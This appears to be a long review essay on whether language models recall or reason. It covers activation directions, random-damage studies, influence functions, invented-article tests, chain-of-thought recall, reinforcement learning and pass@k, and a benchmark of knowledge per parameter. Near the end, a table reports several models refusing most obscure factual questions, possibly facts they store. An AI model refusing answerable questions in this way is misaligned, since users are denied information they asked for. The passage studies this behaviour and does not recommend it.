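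Fartale and colleagues also claim that, in three model families, early and middle layers support recall and later layers support reasoning. But they describe experiments on only the one Qwen model. Among the layers they list as consistently specialized, the reasoning layers are 1, 2 and 18, and the recall layers run from 3 to 25. Two of the three reasoning layers therefore come before any recall layer, which contradicts the claim.

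Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked at activations instead of weights. They gave four families of models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, questions that call for reasoning, such as school mathematics, and questions that call for memory, such as those in PopQA. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted a further set of exam questions into the two groups. At each layer, the researchers then computed

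r = average activations on reasoning questions − average activations on memory questions

using the activations at the last token of the question. The result is a single direction in the space of activations. In the middle layers, most reasoning questions fell on one side of it and most memory questions on the other, in English and Chinese alike. Programming tasks, which need both, fell near the boundary.

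To test whether this direction affects the answers, Hong and colleagues added a multiple of r to the activations for reasoning questions and subtracted a multiple of it for memory questions. Scores rose by 0 to 15.5 points across six benchmarks. The gains on GSM8K were only 0.8 to 4.1 points. Pushing the activations away from reasoning lowered scores more on GSM8K problems with changed numbers than on the originals, which the models may have seen in training.

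So the direction has some influence on how a model answers. But the researchers chose which way to push based on the type of question and tuned the strength of the push on similar questions, so part of the gain may come from that information. The result also doesn't show that recall and reasoning use different weights. The same weights could produce both kinds of activation, just as they do for questions about sport and questions about chemistry.

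In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) disputes the assumption that the direction separating the two kinds of question stays fixed when the model trains further. He accepts that a single direction can separate them, and found one that does so in Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. On 400 questions of similar length, that direction classified 99.75% correctly, the same share as a probe that used all 1,024 numbers in an activation.

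To test this, Nabi compared the model with a version that someone else had trained on school mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, averaged 0.453 across layers. Random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions almost always have a cosine within 0.1 of zero, so the two were clearly related but far from the same. The new direction still separated the questions almost perfectly.

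A control in the same study gives a stronger reason to doubt the idea of a reasoning direction. A classifier that used only the words in each question got 96% right. Mathematics problems and trivia questions have different vocabularies, so a direction that represents a question's subject would separate them just as well as one that represents a need to reason. Nabi didn't alter any activations to see whether the answers changed, so he can't tell these possibilities apart. Hong and colleagues' direction did separate reasoning questions from memory questions within several subjects, which makes a purely topical explanation less likely for their models.

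### Random damage is selective too

Random damage to a model makes some abilities fail before others, so a selective loss does not by itself show that an ability has a separate store. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) reports this pattern in eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, tested on 16 tasks with short answers. Wang and Bagci added random noise to the weights, set random weights to zero, silenced random neurons or removed random layers. Within a model, the tasks failed in nearly the same order whatever the type of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90. The order was largely the same under pruning and quantization, which use sample text to choose what to remove or round (0.875).

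A simple formula described the decline well:

share of ability kept ≈ exp(−n × h)

Here h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for all tasks, and n is the fragility of a task. The share kept counts only accuracy above guessing. In a made-up example, damage of strength 0.5 leaves 78% of an ability with fragility 0.5 but only 22% of one with fragility 3. A researcher who saw those two numbers might conclude that the damage had hit the part of the network that stores the second ability, even though the damage was spread at random.

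Tasks failed later if the intact model gave the right answer a much higher probability than the most likely wrong one. Facts with rare answers failed before facts with common ones, and arithmetic failed sooner with each additional number in the sum. Merullo and colleagues saw a very similar pattern with company executives and the three-part sum about sheep. This may also explain the difference between closed-book and open-book questions, since a passage that contains the answer probably raises the probability the model gives that answer.

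Recall is not always the first ability to fail. In Wang and Bagci's tests, the capitals of well-known countries were among the last things the models lost. Models could still pick the right answer from a list when they could no longer write it out, and they failed even earlier if they had to put it in a fixed template. Wang and Bagci could recalculate 13 published rankings of fragile tasks. In nine of them, the differences between tasks shrank, disappeared or reversed after they corrected for guessing or compared tasks in the same format. This criticism applies less to Jin and colleagues' comparison of closed-book and open-book questions than to most, because both kinds of question required the model to write out the exact answer.

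The shared order broke down for longer answers, where the pattern can reverse. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, found that pruning hurt models that write long chains of thought more than it hurt typical language modeling. This was partly because pruning methods usually try to preserve how a model processes its input, whereas these models do most of their computation while writing. Including the model's own chains of thought in the sample text used for pruning improved the results considerably.

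Some of the apparent loss of reasoning may be a failure to stop. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes pruned models that reach the correct answer but then keep repeating themselves instead of giving it as their final answer. Its scoring accepts only a final answer, so these models get no credit for their correct reasoning. But pruning can also damage arithmetic itself. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), removing whole layers cut accuracy on simple arithmetic to 29% on average, and further training recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Removing layers also shortens the computation, which matters for calculation, as the results from looped models showed.

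Fragility probably doesn't explain everything, though. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with Balanced Subnet, a method that uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to remove. The two edits raised the loss on ordinary text by similar amounts but harmed different tasks.

| Benchmark | Original | Flat directions removed | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
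| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Adjective order | 77.2 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| Plausible sentences about sport | 84.0 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

The scores look like a double dissociation between arithmetic and adjective order. If these tasks differed only in fragility, both edits should have hurt the same ones most. But Balanced Subnet sometimes makes the model keep repeating one word, even after ordinary prompts, which could lower a score without the ability being lost. The arithmetic results are harder to dismiss, but Balanced Subnet also disturbed the model's ranking of likely next tokens less, so it may have been the milder edit for most questions. The flat directions in those three layers probably matter more to arithmetic than to most other tasks, but arithmetic may depend just as heavily on weights that neither edit touched.

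## Whether an answer was recalled or worked out

When Merullo and colleagues removed flat weight directions, the model kept most of its logical reasoning, but they could not tell from this whether the intact model had stored the sum of 20, 80 and 160 or calculated it. Some researchers instead search the training text for documents that made a particular answer more probable. Others change the names and numbers in a question to see whether the model can still solve it.

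### Tracing an answer to training documents

To find out whether a document contributed to an answer, one could train the model again without that document and see whether the answer becomes less probable. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied them to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The calculation has five steps:

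1. Take a question and the model's answer, and work out how a small change in each parameter would alter the logarithm of the answer's probability.
2. Take a training document, and work out which way training on it pushes each parameter.
3. Divide each push by the curvature of the loss in that direction. A document moves the parameters less along a sharply curved direction, because moving them would raise the loss on the rest of the training text.
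4. Multiply the results of steps 1 and 3, parameter by parameter, and add up the products. A positive total means that the document made the answer more probable.
5. Divide the total by the amount of information in the answer, which makes long and short answers comparable.

Suppose a model has two parameters. Raising the first by one unit adds 2 to the log-probability of the answer, and raising the second by one unit adds 1. Training on a document pushes the first parameter up by 1 and the second down by 1. If the curvature is 1 in both directions, the document's influence is 2 − 1 = 1, so it makes the answer more likely. If the curvature in the first direction is 4 instead, the influence is 2/4 − 1 = −0.5, so the document makes the answer less likely.

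The full table of curvatures would be far too large for a real model, so Ruis and colleagues used a refinement of K-FAC, the approximation behind Merullo and colleagues' edit. They also counted only the feed-forward layers. To check the scores, they removed documents from a fine-tuning set according to their influence and retrained the smaller model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random.

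### What the influential documents contained

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain or the year the Beinecke Library opened, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics that the models could do reliably if they wrote out the steps. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also did arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. For every question, Ruis and colleagues ranked the same 5 million 512-token documents, drawn from throughout pretraining.

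| What the top documents contained | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to the factual question, in the top 500 | 55% of questions | 30% of questions |
| Answer to the reasoning question, in the top 500 | 7.4% of questions | None |
| A method for calculating slopes, in the top 100 | 16 of 20 slope questions | 20 of 20 slope questions |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower share. The most influential documents for the reasoning questions rarely contained the answer but often showed how to get it. One was a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line, and another was a multiple-choice question about the slope formula. Posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top of the reasoning rankings ten times as often as their share of the training text would predict.

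A document that teaches a method should help with every question that needs the method. Ruis and colleagues therefore calculated, for pairs of questions, how closely the 5 million influence scores for one question matched those for the other. The scores for pairs of slope questions were positively correlated even though the numbers in the questions differed, and most of the other mathematical tasks gave similar results. For most pairs of factual questions, the scores were uncorrelated, as expected if a document about Everest doesn't help answer a question about the Beinecke Library. The correlations mostly disappeared for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, so similar wording was not the main cause. The layout of the written steps explained some of the correlation.

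Unexpectedly, the top-ranked documents in the larger model held a larger share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model has to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over many documents. This explanation agrees with the evidence on exposures, but they also say the result could be noise.

The study's main weakness is that it ranked documents from only a sample of the training text, 2.5 billion tokens. Ranking all of the text for a single question would take about as much computing as pretraining. A model that copied its solutions from a few rare documents outside the sample could have produced the same rankings. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because answers to individual steps did appear in the sample without being influential. They found such answers for 13 of the 20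 arithmetic questions, but only three in total for slopes and equations.

Even for arithmetic, an answer's absence from the high-scoring documents is weak evidence against memorization. A product like 3 × 7 = 21 occurs in so many documents that each one would have little influence and get a low score even if the model had memorized the product. The correlations and the slope methods are better evidence because they show that documents about a procedure affect the answers to many questions. This supports the view that these models work out slopes with a general method, but it remains uncertain whether they calculated or recalled the small sums within it.

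### The same questions about invented things

Influence functions require the training text, which many developers keep private, but testing a model on questions with changed content requires only the model. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten invented versions of every article by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent, so that the dead and injured still added up to the total casualties and events stayed in order. The article was always in the prompt, so a model could find or work out every answer without already knowing the subject.

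All nine models that Tighidet and colleagues tested did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 15.7 points comes from one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on one type of question, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 24.8. The table compares the drop on reasoning questions with the drop on questions that only required the model to find a statement in the text.

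| Model | Drop in reasoning (points) | Drop in finding a statement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 8.1 | 9.3 |

For several models, unfamiliar content hurt reading about as much as it hurt reasoning. Familiar names may be easier to keep track of in a long passage. On reasoning questions with the same answer in both versions, score changes ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models got significantly worse. This suggests that familiarity helps mainly when the answer itself depends on a known name or number.

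Tighidet and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation for the errors, that the models skip the reasoning and repeat a memorized answer. If so, a model asked about an invented space program should often give Apollo's answer. But only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions about invented versions matched the answer for the real version, and the researchers conclude that direct recall is not the main cause.

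That conclusion is right about the errors, but it leaves out the correct answers. Once the researchers had replaced every name and date, little in the text would have prompted a model to recall Apollo. On the original article, however, a model could have answered correctly from memory, which it couldn't do on the invented version. The low rate therefore shows that models don't force stored answers onto unfamiliar text, but not how often they use them on familiar text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered 92.3% of all questions about invented subjects correctly, compared with 95.7% for real ones, so most of its success can't have depended on remembering the subject.

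A chain of thought did not remove the difference between real and invented subjects. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes a chain of thought, scored 15.0 points higher than OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on reasoning questions about real subjects and 12.6 points higher on questions about invented ones. When the researchers replaced only some of the names and numbers, accuracy fell as the share replaced rose toward half, then partly recovered as it rose further. A half-altered article contradicts what the model learned in training about subjects it can still identify, and this seems to be harder to handle than a wholly unfamiliar article.

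### When memory and the prompt disagree

*Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) studies such contradictions in their simplest form, repeating a 2023 experiment by Yu and colleagues. The prompt contains the claim that London is the capital of Poland, followed by a question about what Poland's capital is. The answer "Warsaw" comes from the model's parameters, and "London" comes from the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues tried 47,299 such prompts on 31 models, and added questions about sports, books, companies and languages.

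Larger models were more likely to give the answer they had memorized when the prompt contradicted it. This is partly because some smaller models hadn't memorized the answer at all. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name any of the book authors even without a contradiction, so they followed the prompt when it supplied one. In 17 of the 31 models, the model gave the memorized answer more often for countries that people write about frequently. The two largest Qwen3 models didn't show this pattern, possibly because they had trained on so much text that they had memorized facts about even the rarer countries well.

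Rewording the question changed how often a model relied on memory by up to 80 percentage points, according to the paper's abstract. The detailed results include a shift of 95 points, when Qwen3-14B had to complete "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of answering the question. An irrelevant paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, but lowered it by tens of points in some Qwen3 and Ministral models.

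So one form of question can't show whether a model generally relies on its memory or its prompt. This also applies to Jin and colleagues' pruning experiment, which used the DissentQA test to give the model passages that contradicted its memory. It is still fair to compare the model before and after pruning using the same wording, but a different wording might have moved the threshold.

### Thinking in order to remember

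The methods so far treat recall and reasoning as alternatives, but *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they are hard to separate, even on simple factual questions. The study used models that can answer either directly or after writing a chain of thought, so the two modes could be compared with identical parameters. Most of the questions asked for a single fact, such as the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. These questions require no calculation, so a chain of thought would seem unnecessary.

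The researchers drew up to 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is right. The chain of thought still raised pass@k for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. There was no sign that it helped more on the few questions that did require several steps. The table gives the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on a single attempt, in percent.

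| What comes before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think." over and over | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| The model's own chain of thought | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Only chains whose stated facts are all correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

The second row isolates what Gekhman and colleagues call the computational buffer. They replaced the chain of thought with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. This text contains no information, but the model processes each additional token with all its layers and can use the results when it answers. A single "Let me think." did consistently worse than the repeated version, so switching the model into its thinking mode doesn't explain the gain by itself. On SimpleQA-Verified, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and became less useful beyond that. Looped models likewise used stored facts better when they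 ran their layers more times.

Filler never did as well as a real chain of thought over many attempts. The rest of the gain came from factual priming, in which the model writes down related facts that make the right one easier to retrieve. To show this, the researchers extracted the facts from the chains of thought, deleted any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. These facts recovered most of the improvement and worked much better than filler of similar length.

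*Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026), a summary for Google Research, illustrates this with a question about the tenth king of Nepal. The model gave a wrong name when asked directly, but the right one when it first listed the other nine kings. Training text probably mentions this king by name, or after his predecessor, far more often than by his number. If so, listing the other kings helps the model recall a name that it couldn't recall from the number alone.

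Priming can lead to wrong answers, because the related facts may be wrong. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of the chains with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 32.2% of those with at least one error. Much of this gap arises because hard questions produce more false intermediate facts and more wrong answers. A smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared chains for the same question, which suggests that a false intermediate fact itself makes a wrong answer more likely.

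A chain of thought can help a model recall facts without creating knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (2026) separates facts that a model has encoded but can't state directly from facts that it hasn't encoded. It reports that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts and at most 20% of the others. A closed-book test without a chain of thought therefore underestimates what the parameters hold.

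Listing the kings of Nepal in order until one reaches the tenth fits Nwadike and colleagues' definition of reasoning as search quite well, but every item on the list is a stored fact. This makes it hard to define reasoning as separate from recall. The two are better understood here as parts of one process, in which the parameters supply the facts and a procedure determines which one to retrieve next.

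A written derivation doesn't prove that the model needed it. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off chains of thought at various points and made the model answer at once. By their measure, a model with 32 billion parameters had the right answer before its text contained it about 53% of the time on school mathematics in English, but only 6% of the time on competition problems. On hard problems, at least, the written steps seem to help the model reach the answer. An early answer may come from rapid internal calculation or from having seen the problem in training, and the researchers found signs of partial memorization.

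### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't have memorized a solution that didn't exist when it was trained, so open problems in mathematics provide a test that needs neither the training text nor altered questions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) selected 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so a lucky guess or a plausible but flawed argument gets no credit.

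According to Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, Bloom chose problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced them. He estimated that AI systems had previously solved three to five Erdős problems of this standard. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

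Two proofs are enough to show that a system can reach results it did not store, but it may still have relied on memory. A new proof may combine known lemmas and techniques, and a forgotten paper may contain most of the argument. The low score is also weak evidence about the balance between recall and reasoning, because human mathematicians had failed to solve these problems too.

The result also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because models like GPT-6 Astra have gone through reinforcement learning and write long chains of thought. If reinforcement learning created their ability to reason, the proofs are not evidence of what pretraining put into the parameters.

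### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning

In the usual form of this training, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the rewarded solutions more probable. The pretrained model that developers start from is called the base model.

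Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this procedure mostly brings out abilities that the base model already has. Their argument depends on pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

To see why the choice of k matters, suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to zero.

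| Model | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.5% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30% | 50% |

The trained model solves far more problems than the base model when each gets one attempt, but the base model solves more when each gets a hundred. This is because the base model still occasionally finds solutions that the trained model no longer produces.

Yue and colleagues observed this pattern in models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models led at small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In another training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

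Giving a model many attempts also gives it more chances to reach the right number through faulty reasoning. To check for this, the researchers read solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results support the same conclusion, and lucky guesses are unlikely in programming because a program has to pass a series of tests.

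Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was about as high as for the likelier of the base model's own solutions, which suggests that the base model could have written them itself. They checked this on only two competition problems. Unlike reinforcement learning, which only scores a model's own solutions, distillation trains the model on chains of thought written by a stronger one, and it raised pass@k at every k.

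A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit. In some of Yue and colleagues' experiments, each training step used 8 solutions to each of 128 problems, so the rewards supplied at most 1,024 bits per step. That is about enough to specify 19 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. Training of this kind can't add many facts. It could still add a procedure, since a rule takes few bits to specify, so this limit doesn't settle the dispute about reasoning.

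Some of the gains from reinforcement learning may come from better access to stored facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't retrieve facts from their parameters as well as they could by default, and that training them with rewards for correct answers to quiz questions can improve this. Gekhman and colleagues point out that chains of thought improved factual recall even at large k, unlike the training in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible because Gekhman and colleagues compared a single model with its thinking switched on and off, while Yue and colleagues compared a model before and after training.

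Other replies try to change the training. In 2025, He, Fried and Welleck proposed giving more reward to correct solutions to which the model assigns low probability, to counter the narrowing that Yue and colleagues describe. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite of Yue and colleagues for training with a curriculum, a planned order of problems. Order might matter because if a model fails every attempt at a hard problem, all its rewards are 0 and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Practice on easier problems could raise its chance of solving the hard one.

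The larger problem with the pass@k argument is that it treats a whole solution as the unit of reasoning. Suppose a proof takes 40 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, so it would fail at any practical k. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the chance rises to 67%. The base model could already produce each step but could not, in practice, complete the proof, so whether reinforcement learning has "added" anything depends on whether one counts steps or proofs.

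Yue and colleagues' evidence is convincing for the models they tested. Most of those models had trained on fairly small sets of problems, with solutions short enough for the base model to find by chance. The researchers left open whether much more training would let a model outperform its base model. The systems that attempted the Erdős problems would be good ones to test, but Adamczewski and Bloom tested only finished models. A direct test would be to give GPT-6 Astra's base model the same two problems and allow it many thousands of attempts.

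## How much released models know for their size

Many developers publish their models' parameter counts, so researchers can check whether larger models know more and whether new models know more than old ones of the same size. Bojie Li, whose formula divides parameters among facts, procedures and language, made such a comparison in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which he released in April 2026 and later revised. Li is the paper's only author and the chief scientist of Pine AI, a startup that makes an AI assistant.

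The revision responds to *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, in which Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran Li's analysis and found several errors. Li replied that his AI agent and a coding tool had generated the paper, code and questions in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them before he posted them. A coding agent also ran the experiments and wrote the text of the revision under his direction. The paper therefore needs more independent checking than most.

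### Questions sorted by which models can answer them

The benchmark has 1,400 questions. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, 557 come from Wikidata, and 97 are manual additions. The other 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author, so a lucky guess at the field earns at most half credit.

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200, using six reference models of increasing strength. A question belongs to the tier of the weakest reference model that answers it correctly.

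| Tier | Reference model | Parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | Capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | Year of the Battle of Hastings |
| 4 | Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | Field of the researcher Peter Druschel |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | Field of the researcher Jeffrey Helt |
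| 7 | None | | Country of Tadekho Hill |

A model's score is its average accuracy across the seven tiers. Wrong answers and refusals both count as zero. For the revision, Li removed 89 questions, nearly all because they could refer to more than one person or thing.

### Size and recall

Li tested 201 models and fitted a line to 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These 93 models range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

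accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The line gives 40% for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for a trillion, so each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points. It accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). The tiers count equally, although the world contains far more obscure facts than famous ones, so a gain of 16 points doesn't mean that the larger model knows only 16% more facts.

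The figure of 16 points also depends heavily on how Li built the tiers. Suppose each reference model answered every question up to its own tier and none beyond it. Qwen2.5 0.5B would then score 1/7 and Kimi K2.5 would score 5/7, a gain of 57 points for a 2,000-fold increase in size. That is about 17 points for each tenfold increase, close to the slope Li measured.

Li tested how closely the models follow the line by leaving out each one in turn, refitting the line and estimating the missing model's size from its score. Half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of 3. Li also cites a similar pattern on other questions from Kandpal and colleagues (2023), who found that accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of model size in the BLOOM family, with an R² of 0.98.

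Li probably made his fit look better than it is by dropping about 15% of the candidate questions because a stronger reference model got them wrong and a weaker one got them right. He takes these reversals as a sign that a question is ambiguous. Some surely were, but others may have been clear questions about facts that were more common in the weaker model's training text. Dropping those removes evidence against a link between size and knowledge. Li's leave-one-out test doesn't solve this, because it removes a reference model from the fit without restoring the dropped questions.

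He also excluded some open-weight models from the 93 because they refused unusually often or because later training had damaged them. In a different test with 100 open-weight models, size alone gave an R² of 0.815.

For the 41 mixture-of-experts models among the 93, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number active for each token, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This agrees with Jelassi and colleagues' phone-book experiment. Sturb and LawrenceC also found that total parameters were the better predictor, but they consider the gap in R² exaggerated, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters and such a narrow range lowers R² by itself. In the first version of the paper, estimates of size based on active parameters had a typical error only 13% larger than those based on total parameters.

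Models of similar size can still score very differently. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 74.8%, while Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, with 300 billion, scored 53.8%. On the line, DeepSeek's score is typical of a model with 1.5 trillion parameters and ERNIE's of one with 73 billion. If both models had been full of the kind of facts Li tested and equally likely to attempt an answer, their scores would have been about the same. Capacity limits how many facts a model can store, but how close it gets to that limit seems to depend on its training.

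### Old and new models of the same size

Li's central test concerns a trend that Xiao and colleagues (2024) described in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They defined a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its benchmark scores, divided by the model's actual parameter count. A 7-billion-parameter model that performs like a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Xiao and colleagues attributed such gains to better data, algorithms and architecture, and expected the trend to continue "for a considerable period".

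Li argues that this trend can't extend to facts, because they are incompressible. To test this, he used 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + b₂ × months

where b₂ is the monthly change in accuracy at a fixed size. He took the doubling time to be 3.5 months. If the Densing Law held for rare facts, a new model would know as much as a model twice its size that came out 3.5 months earlier. Doubling the size of a model adds about 4.5 points in this sample, so b₂ should be 4.5 / 3.5, or about 1.3 points a month.

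The measured value was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Over the whole period, the Densing Law implies a gain of about 42 points. The measured trend implies a gain of about 4, and the true gain could be zero.

Li then made the same calculation for four well-known benchmarks, using scores that developers had published.

| Benchmark | Content | Models | R² with size | Points per month at fixed size |
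|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Li's questions | Facts of varying obscurity | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

(The last figure differs from 0.13 because it comes from the 93 models used to fit the line.)

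A model released a year later than another of the same size would typically score about 24 points higher on GPQA Diamond but hardly any higher on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA result rests on only ten models, and the formula has three numbers to fit, so one unusual model could change the slope considerably. Developers also choose which scores to publish, and they mostly publish SimpleQA scores for their larger models. SimpleQA therefore adds little to the evidence from Li's own questions.

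That evidence has held up well. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the time test on the first version's data. They controlled for developer and model family, excluded models with thinking switched on, excluded the open-weight reference models, and changed the scoring. In every case, the trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero. They object only to Li's claim to have falsified the Densing Law. Xiao and colleagues based the law on widely used benchmarks and did not intend it to cover recall of rare facts, so Li has found a limit to its scope.

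His result is also consistent with slow progress. At the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.33 points a month, models of a given size would gain as much factual knowledge every 14 months as they would from doubling their parameters. That is a quarter of the Densing Law's rate, but still substantial.

### What the two trends imply

The argument from compressibility predicts the flat trend for facts, but the trend does not show that models have run out of room. Li himself points out that if procedures and grammar take up fewer parameters, the freed parameters can hold more facts. If models were already full, recall at a fixed size should have risen as reasoning became more compact. It barely rose, so either procedures and grammar never took up much room or something else limits the recall of rare facts.

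The most likely limit is how often a model sees each fact in training, because spare capacity doesn't help it learn a fact it has rarely seen. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score also suggests that other models of its size could have learned many more facts. The average across developers may be flat partly because they have not tried to teach their models obscure facts.

The rise in reasoning scores also has more than one possible explanation. Li attributes it to more efficient use of the parameters that hold procedures and language. But newer models often write a long chain of thought, which gives them more computation per question with the same parameters. They may also have trained for longer. Sturb and LawrenceC ask whether the Densing Law could result from developers using more and more computing power on small models. GPQA Diamond also requires scientific knowledge, which developers can add by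 choosing suitable training text. Small models have become much better at such questions, but the trend can't show that the procedures now occupy fewer parameters.

### Refusals and wrong answers

Li's scoring counts a refusal as not knowing the fact, although a model may refuse to state a fact it has stored. The table shows how some models responded to tier 5 questions, in percent. The last column is 100 minus the first two and consists almost entirely of refusals.

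| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77 | 8 | 15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 | 1 | 84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25 | 2 | 73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15 | 85 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 2 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, thinking | 84 | 12 | 4 |

Li's line puts Claude Sonnet 4 at about a twentieth of the size of its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is much more likely that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4 to refuse to answer when unsure. Li agrees, but cautions that the older model's correct answers don't prove that the newer one still stores those facts.

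DeepSeek V4 Pro is a clearer case because it has the same 1.6 trillion parameters in both rows. Its overall score corresponds to 2.2 trillion parameters with thinking switched on and 181 billion with thinking off.

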